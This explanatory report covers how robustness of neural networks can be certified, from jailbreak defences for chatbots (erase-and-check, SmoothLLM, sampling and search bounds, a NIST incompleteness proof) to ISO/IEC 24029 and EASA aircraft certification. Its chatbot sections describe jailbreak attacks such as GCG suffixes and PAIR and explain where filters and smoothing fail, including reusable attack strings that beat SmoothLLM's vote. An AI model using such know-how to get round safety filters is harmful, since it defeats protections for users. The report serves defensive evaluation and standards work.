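The proof guarantees that the developer calculated the number correctly, but the number is only statistically correlated with performance on new data. An assessor would have to set a threshold for each kind of task, using models of known quality. The method also assumes that someone has authenticated the training data, so it does not protect against a provider who can freely choose or alter them. A low value does not rule out adversarial examples either, because directional sharpness measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, while an attacker changes the input.

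## Certificates for language models

The hospital that uses a network to sort X-rays might also run a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Much of the research on attacks against chatbots concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to fulfil a request it is supposed to refuse. A certificate would have to guarantee that no jailbreak of a stated kind works.

### Why a small radius does not suit text

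Text consists of separate tokens with nothing halfway between them, so it has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. Adding a single word can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "the scan shows atelectasis" becomes "the scan shows no atelectasis". A robust chatbot should treat these two sentences differently.

Attackers do not need to keep their changes small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that a user who wants to get past a chatbot's safeguards does not have to hide the changes. The added text can be longer than the request, and an attacker who rewords or translates the request may change every word. A small radius would therefore cover some changes that ought to alter the answer and miss most of the changes attackers make.

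The output also makes certification difficult. Unlike a classifier, a language model generates its answer token by token, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Nobody can list all harmful answers, so researchers rely on a judge, such as a list of banned words, a classifier or another language model. Their certificates cover only the harm that the judge detects.

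### Erase-and-check

Kumar's group certify a filter that labels each prompt safe or harmful before it reaches the chatbot. The attacker starts with a harmful request and appends up to d tokens to make the filter label the result safe. The group's procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version made by removing the last 1 to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these harmful.

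If the attacker appended at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, erase-and-check blocks the attacked prompt, whatever tokens were added. The share of attacked prompts it blocks is therefore at least the share of original requests that the filter recognises as harmful.

An assessor can measure this certified accuracy without running any attacks. Certified accuracy was 92% on 520 harmful requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the group trained for the task. A larger d gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake, though it does not lower certified accuracy. With d = 20, the two versions labelled 97% and 98% of safe prompts correctly. A standard would also have to set a minimum accuracy on safe prompts, since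 a filter that blocks everything has a certified accuracy of 100%.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 50 tokens and d = 20, the procedure has to check 21 versions if the added tokens come at the end, 811 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and about 114 trillion if they can be scattered. On one graphics card, the procedure with DistilBERT averaged 0.3 seconds per prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, the group tested at most six, which took 28 seconds. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught over 90% of the tested attacks that added tokens at the end of a prompt, but this shortcut has no guarantee.

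The certificate covers only text added to a request. If an attacker rewords the request, erasing text cannot recover the original. The 92% figure also comes from one collection of harmful requests, and the filter may recognise a smaller share of the harmful requests that a hospital's chatbot receives.

### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapt a method that certifies image classifiers by taking a vote over noisy copies of an image. Their program makes N copies of a prompt, replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random, and runs the language model on all of them. A judge marks each response as harmful or harmless. The user receives one of the responses from the majority.

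SmoothLLM relies on many attacks failing when a few characters of the prompt are changed. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a widely used attack, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and about half the time against Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1% when it used more than six altered copies of the prompt. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that works through the meaning of the prompt, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

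Unlike the guarantee for smoothed image classifiers, SmoothLLM's depends on the assumption that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* and found that it rarely holds. The attack's success rate fell gradually as they changed more characters. On Llama 2, the curve they fitted to the results levels off at 1.3% rather than zero.

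They therefore assume only that an attack rarely succeeds after k changes. In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which the attacker added, and the program changes 24 characters in each copy. The defence's success rate follows in three steps:

1. On average, 10 of the 24 changes fall within the attacker's string. The chance that at least 6 do is 97.8%.
2. According to the fitted curve, an attack succeeds about 4.4% of the time after six changes. Rounding this up to 5%, a single copy produces a harmless response with a probability of at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 0.929.
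3. With ten copies, the defence fails only if at least six responses are harmful:

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \sum_{j=6}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.071^{\,j}\; 0.929^{\,10-j} \;\approx\; 0.00002$$

The calculation behind the failure rate of 1 in 50,000 requires the 5% limit to hold for every attack string, but the fitted curve is an average over many strings. Suppose 4% of strings survive all changes and the rest never do. The average success rate is then 4%, within the limit, but those few strings beat the vote almost every time. An attacker can search for one and reuse it. The result is therefore an estimate for known attacks rather than a worst-case guarantee. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that applies to smoothing defences of this type in general.

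Ten copies also require ten runs of the language model for every answer, and the random changes make prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday physical situations, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Bounds for a single prompt

Another approach is to leave out the attacker and ask how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explain the basic method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. An assessor collects n independent answers, and a judge marks each one. If the true probability of a harmful answer is p, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a two-sided interval with 95% confidence, the upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

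$$(1-p)^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

After 1,000 answers, none of them harmful, the hospital could state with 95% confidence that its chatbot gives a harmful answer to this prompt at most 0.37% of the time. If a million patients sent the prompt, that limit would still allow 3,700 harmful answers. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about 3.7 billion answers, all harmless.

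Sampling also tends to miss rare harmful answers. Nazeri and colleagues search for them in a tree of the model's possible outputs, where each branch is a possible next token with a known probability. They steer the search towards branches that look harmful and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The total is a lower limit on p that holds with certainty, so it can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe.

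Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute lower and upper limits on the probability of a harmful answer with *BEAVER*, which always extends the most probable unfinished answer next. Suppose it has found harmless answers with a total probability of 0.90 and harmful ones with a total of 0.02. The remaining 0.08 could be harmless or harmful, so the probability of a harmful answer lies between 0.02 and 0.10. The limits are valid whenever the user stops the search.

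Proving that a prompt is safe takes far more work than proving that it is risky. If a standard allowed harmful answers 1% of the time, BEAVER could reject a prompt once it had found harmful answers with a total probability above 1%. To pass the prompt, it would have to find harmless answers with a total probability of at least 99%. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so proving a prompt safe is much more realistic when replies are short.

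Wadhwa's group tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. Using BEAVER, the group proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as with a sampling method, and needed fewer model runs. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the group sampled the reasoning and calculated limits only for the answer that followed.

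### Distributions of prompts and conversations

A certificate for one prompt is of little use to a hospital whose patients write their own prompts. An assessor can extend it by drawing prompts at random from a stated distribution. The distribution then defines what the certificate covers, much as the radius does for images. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with adversarial instructions placed around the same request. For every model and task tested, at least 42% of these instructions made the model risky, with 95% confidence.

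The bounds are often wide. *Lumos* (2025) gives results for ten prompts, each combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks. For seven of the prompts, the lower bound on the probability that Qwen3-4B was safe ranged from 54% to 79%, and the upper bound was 100%. For the other three, the upper bound was 21% or less. These bounds are tight enough to justify rejecting the model for some uses, but not approving it for any demanding use.

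A developer may also want to choose among several settings of a guardrail, the software that checks a model's inputs or outputs. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the risk of harmful output, and identifies a set of settings that keep this risk below a given level. It corrects for the number of settings tested. Without this correction, a developer who independently tested 20 unsafe settings, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, would have a 64% chance of approving at least one.

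The chance of failure accumulates over a conversation. If a model has at least a 99% chance of being safe at every turn, multiplying these probabilities guarantees only an 82% chance over 20 turns and 37% over 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) reduces this loss by grouping similar stretches of conversation into modes. It calculates separate bounds for turns within a mode and for moves between modes, and accounts for how the safety margin changes over time. An assessor would have to check that this description of the conversation still fits when an attacker gradually steers it towards a harmful request.

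*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) avoids choosing a prompt distribution by limiting the probability of each off-topic response for every prompt. For a system that handles ten requests per second, the suggested limit is about 10⁻⁹, which would allow a given off-topic response roughly once every three years. However, the limit applies to each response separately, and there are a great many off-topic responses. If a million of them each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the model would give one of them once in 1,000 answers.

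### Robustness figures in system cards

Leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with most of their major models. The robustness figures in these cards are measurements, such as how often a model refused harmful requests or how often a particular set of attacks succeeded. They are comparable to an image classifier's robust accuracy, not its certified accuracy.

To turn such a figure into a statistical certificate, the laboratory would have to state precisely how it chose the prompts, which judge it used, how the model sampled its answers and how large the margin of error is. If a card reported no successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the limit would be 0.37%, as in the hospital's case. That limit would apply only to attempts drawn in the same way, not to those of an attacker who keeps trying new prompts until one works.

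Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish a certified share of risky prompts for a stated judge and distribution. Anyone with the weights could recompute the share, and a hospital could replace the distribution with prompts from its own patients. For a closed model, an outside assessor would need the developer to supply next-token probabilities.

### NIST's proof

NIST's June 2026 announcement concerns a proof by one of its scientists. Vassilev (2026) published it in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and his 2025 preprint gives the details. He considers a policy that divides all possible prompts into acceptable ones and blocked ones, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. He first assumes that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. The set of blocked prompts is then infinite, because someone can always lengthen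 a harmful prompt by adding harmless text.

The theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that it cannot verify. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
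3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt x, and outputs x.
4. This program is short, because only the number n in it varies. If n is one million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof, although the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

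Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. He extends the theorem to real models, which limit prompt length, by assuming that the policy has far fewer rules than there are potentially harmful prompts.

NIST infers that developers should treat security as ongoing work. Vassilev recommends that they constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails to block them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make successful attacks too difficult to find. The proof provides no method for finding a successful prompt, and a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones.

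### Whether the proof rules out bounded claims

The theorem does not imply that jailbreaks will succeed. The statements the checker cannot verify are about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and for most of them no checker can prove that only long programs output them. But a filter that looks for the word still blocks them all. The search in the proof even requires a program that can recognise blocked prompts.

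The extension to real models has another gap. In one of the two cases Vassilev considers, the statement is false for every blocked prompt, so the checker's failure to prove it does not show that a true statement is unprovable.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define more precisely which policies a guardrail, a program that inspects a model's outputs, can enforce perfectly. They assume that the model can produce any text. A guardrail can then block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on all computer code that would ever perform a harmful action does not, because no algorithm can predict for every program whether it would perform one. A guardrail that catches all such code must also block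 infinitely many harmless programs.

This result rules out a general guarantee of perfect guardrails but allows narrower claims. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guardrail exists in principle, although it may be impractical to find or run. The theorem also sets no lower limit on the average error rate. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule against harmful output specify a tolerated error rate, a distribution of uses and an adversary, which is close to what the statistical certificates provide. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that a particular program may still have a safety proof even though no general procedure exists.

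Some bounded claims can still be certified. The guarantee from erase-and-check, for example, covers every possible string of up to d added tokens and needs only a finite number of checks. A hospital could also obtain an exact guarantee for some of its chatbot's actions. If every command passes through a monitor that can stop it, the monitor can block all commands to delete a patient's record, regardless of the prompt that led to them.

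The case for monitoring and updating rests more on experience than on Gödel. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites research in which simple evasion beat six deployed guardrail systems. The amount of work needed to recertify after each update depends on the method. For erase-and-check, an assessor only has to run the new filter on the same collection of harmful requests, which contained 520 prompts for Kumar's group. Repeating the sampling test on that collection would take 520,000 answers, at 1,000 per prompt.

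## ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard for neural network robustness

Every certificate described so far depends on the choice of radius, test images and tool. A standard could settle these choices in advance. The closest existing one is ISO/IEC 24029, a series on neural network robustness from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines terms and describes methods but leaves most of the choices to the user.

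Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks: Overview* (2021), is a technical report, so it gives background and sets no requirements. Part 2, *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), is a full international standard that covers mathematical proofs. Part 3, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025), is a draft that covers tests on data. BSI, the UK's national standards body, released it for comment on 2 February 2026. The latest stage recorded by Serbia's standards institute is the close of the members' vote on 28 April 2026. ISO's catalogue still listed the draft as under development in June.

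### The workflow in Part 1

Part 1 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The definition covers even hardware failure, and no network could meet it literally, so an assessor has to narrow it to something testable. The report describes a workflow for this:

1. State the robustness goals and the metrics.
2. Plan the tests.
3. Run them.
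4. Analyse the results using the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret the analysis.
6. Decide whether the network has met the goals.

If it has not, the team returns to an earlier step, where it may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. This suits a developer who is still improving a product, but in a certification it would let a supplier who failed at a radius of 1/255 switch to an easier metric. A certifying body would therefore have to freeze the first two steps.

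Part 1 sorts robustness tests into three groups. Statistical methods produce reproducible measurements on stated datasets, and formal methods prove a property over a whole set of inputs. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on expert judgement, so another team may get a different result. Each method covers only some aspects of robustness, and assessors usually combine them.

### Domains in Part 2

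The project proposal for Part 2, published by BSI, argues that tests alone are not enough, because performance on some inputs may not predict performance on others. Part 2 therefore describes how to express the network and a requirement mathematically, then run a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

Every requirement applies to a domain, which is a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. For a network that detects faces, the attributes might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and a limit on the camera angle. For the hospital, they could include the type of X-ray machine, the image size and the patients' ages.

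ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of Part 2 only noted that a domain needs clearly defined attributes to be useful in practice. The published text makes this a requirement ("shall"), but only recommends ("should") that the domain be sufficient for the intended task and that the training data resemble the data the network will receive in use.

### Four robustness properties

Part 2 describes four properties and the criteria for checking them. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not taken from the standard.

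| Property | What it concerns | What a criterion states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same | Input domain, output space and expected property | The label stays the same if no brightness value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies | Input domain and thresholds | The probability of atelectasis moves by at most 0.05 under the same changes |
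| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most | Input domain and expected result, or a way to judge the result | The most influential pixels lie in the lungs |
| Reachability | Which situations a system can get into by acting repeatedly | Starting situations, situations to reach or avoid, and a model of the environment | A delivery robot never hits a bed |

Stability is the property that pointwise certificates prove. The published text requires a stability criterion to hold throughout its domain, not just for a set of examples. If the domain were all chest X-rays, current verifiers could not check this, because nobody can specify which combinations of brightness values form a chest X-ray. Part 2 suggests such global properties mainly for inputs with a clear meaning, such as those of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. It also allows local properties, but warns that they do not extend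 to other images.

A stability criterion also relies on knowing in advance what the network should answer. This favours counting only correctly labelled images, but a correct label is not among the things the criterion must state.

An uninformative claim can easily meet the standard's minimum requirement for sensitivity. Every network passes Bindra's check on brain-computer interfaces, but the check would still qualify because it specifies a set of inputs and a threshold.

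Relevance, meaning whether a network relies on the right inputs, is the criterion least suited to certification. ISO/IEC acknowledges that experts may disagree about it and suggests settling the matter by a vote, so two panels could reach different verdicts on the same network.

The published text is meant to standardise vocabulary, but it also contains mistakes in its definitions. It defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when the input changes, but a note adds that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative. The note in the draft had the opposite meaning, which fits the definition. The draft also defined a "model", in the context of model checking, as the formal expression of a theory. The published version gives this definition for "model checking", which is a method.

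### Methods and checks over a model's life

Part 2 groups formal methods into four families:

- Solvers look for an exact answer, for example by turning a ReLU network into an optimisation problem.
- Abstract interpretation encloses the possible values at each layer in a simpler shape, as interval and linear bounds do.
- Reachability analysis follows a system and its environment over many steps, with separate techniques for environments that involve chance.
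- Model checking examines the states that a system can enter.

The best verification method depends on the network. An assessor can translate a binarised network, whose activations take only two values, exactly into a logical formula. A recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory, may first need a simpler model that imitates it. A proof about the simpler model applies to the network only if someone also shows that the two agree. According to Part 2, self-attention is the hardest part of a transformer to verify.

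The standard mentions CROWN as one option for ReLU networks but does not prescribe a tool, so two assessors could get different results for the same image. Neither its four families of methods nor the draft of Part 3 includes smoothing.

The checks differ by stage of the network's life. During development, the team identifies which features the network recognises and checks separability. Before release, it covers parts of the input domain with proofs and measures the effect of changes to the input. Once the network is in use, the team checks robustness on the domain where it operates and looks for changes over time. A hospital's new X-ray machine, for instance, could produce images outside the domain that the supplier verified.

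Deployment has its own check because developers may change a network's arithmetic to suit the hardware. The draft of Part 3 refers to Part 2 and requires any assessment of such a change to consider both the new number format and the order of operations, where applicable. Murray warned about rounding error from both sources.

### Two suppliers and the same text

Suppose two suppliers offer the hospital an X-ray classifier, each with a stability claim that follows Part 2. An assessor could sign this statement for the first, using invented figures:

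> The input domain is chest X-rays of the hospital's adult patients, at 224 by 224 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and every image that differs from one of them by at most 1/255 in each value. The output space is "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis". The expected property is that the network gives the radiologists' label to the X-ray and to all its altered versions. We drew 10,000 X-rays at random after the supplier had committed to the weights. The verifier proved the property for 6,300 of them, including 310 of the 500 that show atelectasis. The agreed minimum was 60%, both overall and for X-rays that show atelectasis.

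The second supplier's statement is shorter:

> The input domain is 100 chest X-rays chosen by the supplier, along with every image that differs from one of them by at most 0.0001 in each brightness value. The output space is "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis", and the expected property is that the label does not change. The supplier's verifier proved the property for all 100 X-rays.

Both statements give the input domain, the output space and the expected property, so both contain what Part 2 requires of a stability criterion. The second is still almost useless. No image file except the original lies within its radius, because brightness values in an 8-bit image are about 0.0039 apart. The supplier could also have chosen a network that answers "no atelectasis" to every image, because the statement does not require correct labels. An assessor could object that 100 tiny regions are not a sufficient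 domain for diagnosing patients, but the standard only recommends that the domain be sufficient.

The suppliers could also differ in the kinds of input change they certify against and in how they train their networks. Part 2's examples include changing a single pixel and rotating a picture by up to five degrees, and its medical example concerns ordinary variation, such as a patient's position or noise in the image. A supplier could certify any of these without considering an attacker. Part 2 does not prescribe a training method, so the second supplier could use any network, although the first would probably need certified training to reach 63%.

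Under Part 2, the hospital cannot use the two figures to rank the suppliers, although the second supplier's 100% would look better in an advertisement than the first supplier's 63%. For an accurate comparison, Part 2 requires that the networks perform the same task and that the criterion cover the same domain and prove the same objective. The two figures do not meet these requirements, which the 2022 draft had described as conditions for a fair comparison rather than as requirements.

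The hospital could avoid the problem by writing the domain, property and minimum from the first statement into its call for bids. Both suppliers would then have to prove the same thing. A standard for chest X-ray software could set these requirements for every hospital, using the terms in ISO/IEC 24029.

### Pass marks in the draft of Part 3

The draft of Part 3 would make the second supplier's approach harder, at least for statistical tests. The supplier would have to describe the changes the network should withstand, justify the thresholds in writing, and use test data that represent the intended domain, which a hand-picked set of 100 healthy patients would not. It would also have to test meaningful combinations of changes, such as poor lighting with noise.

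The supplier would still choose the passing threshold. The draft requires the threshold to be set before the assessment, but a team that didn't set it at the start of the project may do so during development, taking the network's baseline performance into account. A supplier could therefore see roughly how well the network performs before choosing the threshold.

One of the draft's main measures is the drop in performance between normal and altered data, and a system counts as robust in that respect if the drop is smaller than the threshold. This can favour the worse network. The accuracy of De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 78.2% to 41.6% under attack at a radius of 8/255, a drop of 36.6 percentage points. The accuracy of the network trained with CC-Dist fell from 55.2% to 36.4%, a drop of 18.8 points. With a threshold of 20 points, only the second would pass, although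 it classifies fewer images correctly both with and without the attack. A network that always gives the same answer has no drop if the mix of patients stays the same. A certifying body would therefore also have to set a minimum accuracy under attack.

The draft covers adversarial robustness only briefly. The assessor fixes a maximum change to the inputs, attacks them within that limit and measures how many the network gets wrong. The draft lists both the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as suitable attacks, and sets no minimum number of steps. The choice of attack can decide the result, as Wang and colleagues showed with a tissue-image model.

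The draft also allows an assessor to estimate the probability that a network violates a robustness property and compare it with a limit set beforehand. Some methods for estimating this probability concentrate on rare failures, which plain sampling would miss. They can find counterexamples but, according to the draft, they are not sound. A low estimate also gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the failures.

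According to the draft, two other methods are suitable only for comparing networks. The first estimates a local Lipschitz constant from samples and uses it to estimate the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. If the estimated constant is too low, the network will look more robust than it is, an error that Gram iteration avoids. The second method measures how sharply the set of outputs curves.

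After release, the user has to collect representative data regularly and test the network against the original thresholds. If the network keeps learning, the user has to test each updated version on both old and new data. The draft leaves the interval between tests to the user's own risk assessment.

### Adoption and other standards

National and European bodies have adopted parts of the series. BSI published Part 2 as a British Standard in August 2024, and India's standards body, BIS, adopted it unchanged. CEN-CENELEC, which brings together Europe's standards organisations, adopted Part 1 as a technical report in December 2023. Adoption adds a document to the national or European collection but does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it.

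There is little public evidence that assessors have used the series to certify a product. An online shop that sells Part 2 has sponsored listings for two certification bodies under the heading "Get Certified", but these are not evidence that either body certifies neural networks against it. Researchers do refer to the series. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists Parts 1 and 2 among the relevant standards, and *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025), which proposes a way to document the robustness of models that use industrial sensor data, cites both.

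The same proposal cites IEEE 3129-2023, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for testing image recognition services. This standard is narrower than ISO/IEC 24029 and closer to a test specification. Its indicators measure performance under common image faults and adversarial attacks, but they do not prove robustness. In Germany, DIN SPEC 92001-2 sets robustness requirements for AI systems, as *AI at work* (2021) notes.

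Other ISO/IEC documents cover related subjects. ISO/IEC 25059 classes robustness as part of an AI system's reliability. ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure a classifier's performance, and the draft of Part 3 relies on it to compare performance on normal and altered data. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a supplier's certificate for it does not show the hospital how the supplier's network responds to an altered X-ray.

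## Robustness evidence in aircraft certification

ISO/IEC 24029 is voluntary and lets its users set the pass mark. In aviation, an authority must approve an aircraft's design before an airline may carry passengers in it, and the authority also limits how often dangerous failures may occur. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out how to apply this system to neural networks.

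### How authorities approve aircraft software

A failure that could destroy an airliner has to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot demonstrate this, because engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to be 95% confident. Authorities therefore assess how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. They usually rely on the guidance document DO-178C, which sorts software into levels from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A requires the most checks.

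Two of these checks, tracing and structural coverage, do not suit neural networks. Tracing links each piece of code to a written requirement. Structural coverage records which parts of the code the tests have run, because untested code may do something nobody asked for.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) explains why both checks fail. Nobody chose an individual weight to meet a particular requirement, so weights cannot be traced to requirements. Full coverage is too easy to reach because the program that runs a network performs much the same calculations on every input. A few tests might switch each of 300 ReLUs both on and off but exercise almost none of the possible combinations.

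The manufacturer therefore needs another way to show that training has not produced unintended behaviour. Cofer divides this task into three parts. Generalisation concerns new inputs between the training examples. Stability concerns small changes to those examples, and Cofer links it to adversarial inputs. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the set of conditions (such as a range of speeds and altitudes) in which the system is meant to work. Cofer would class a pointwise certificate as evidence of stability, so an aviation engineer and a machine-learning researcher who both ask for "robustness" may want different things.

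### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied whether mathematical proofs could supply some of this evidence and published the results in April 2023 as ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). Learning assurance is EASA's term for the checks on data, training and the trained model that give confidence in a network.

The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from sensor readings taken at several successive moments. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong answer does not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

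Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, wrote the requirements for such an estimator as mathematical properties. The network F returns a number instead of a label, so a stability proof has to limit how far that number can move:

$$|F(x') - F(x)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every allowed change from } x \text{ to } x'$$

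Suppose the estimate is 500 hours and the tolerance τ is 50 hours. If bound propagation shows that the estimate stays between 470 and 540 hours whenever the readings change by at most 5%, the property holds for this input. If the computed range were 430 to 560 hours, the verifier would need tighter bounds or a real counterexample to determine whether the property holds.

Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in the expected direction. For example, if the readings indicate more wear, the estimated life must not increase. A stable network can still break this rule by adding a few hours to the estimate as the bearing deteriorates.

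Collins also gave three networks for this task to the verification competition VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues describe robustness questions in which between 2 and 16 of the inputs can change by 5% to 40%. The monotonicity questions use shifts of 5% to 20%. Other "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Ideally, stability and monotonicity would hold for every sensor history a bearing could produce. Kirov and colleagues replaced this global requirement with local properties around the points of the test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, which encloses all possible outputs, with simulations that search for violations. They report that the approach is workable, but they left calculating how well the local properties represent the global requirement to future work. The global requirement therefore remained unproved,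 and an assessor could not rule out a violation for a bearing whose readings lie outside the checked regions.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can provide evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the agency's certification objectives. It recommends no particular tool and warns that the tools need further development before they can handle large networks and inputs with many values. EASA described some of the methods as efficient means of compliance, accepted ways of showing that a product meets a rule. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the project as an example of what aviation's guidelines have begun to advocate.

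*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that an operator can use health monitoring to earn credit against scheduled maintenance only for tasks that do not concern safety. This limit would apply even to a fully proved estimator.

### ACAS Xu and the advantage of few inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers built a version with 45 small networks, each containing 300 ReLUs. Cofer notes that such systems do not strictly need machine learning, because conventional alternatives exist, but networks save memory or computing time.

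Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for different instructions, such as a strong left turn. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Since every input is a physical quantity with a minimum and a maximum, an engineer can write a rule for a whole class of situations. For example, the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

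The standard test set has ten such properties. Ladner and colleagues check four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 questions. When researchers first tried to answer these questions, some of the computations took days and others never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each question.

Proofs that cover a whole situation can expose faults that a pointwise certificate would miss, because a network can give the same wrong instruction even when its input changes slightly. Cofer, Liu and Osipychev used the verifier Marabou to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned away, as intended, from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

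For some simple systems, Cofer suggests testing the operating domain at high resolution. Five inputs with 100 values each have ten billion combinations, which an engineer could test in under three hours at a million runs per second. If the aircraft also rounded every reading to the nearest tested value, the network would never receive an untested input. Testing every combination is impossible for the hospital's X-rays, which each have 150,528 input values.

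Camera images present the same problem in aircraft. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, avoids it by attaching a second network that generates the images from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then cover ranges of positions and headings instead of pixels. The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these include what a real camera would record.

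Cofer concluded in 2023 that small networks with a few well-defined inputs could meet the requirements even for Level A software, but that image networks could not yet. He also proposed starting with Level D software, whose failure has only minor effects. Existing rules for that level treat the software as a black box and do not require proof that it lacks unintended functions.

### Rules still in draft

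EASA's rules for AI are not yet complete. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a new draft of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

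The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the engineering body SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019. In August 2025 they planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

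Cofer's 2023 outline of the joint standard has four stages:

1. The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, collects complete and representative data for it, and trains the network to a performance target.
2. The manufacturer shows that the trained network generalises and is stable and robust.
3. Engineers turn the network into aircraft software or hardware by conventional methods.
4. They show that the result keeps the trained network's properties on the hardware that the aircraft will use.

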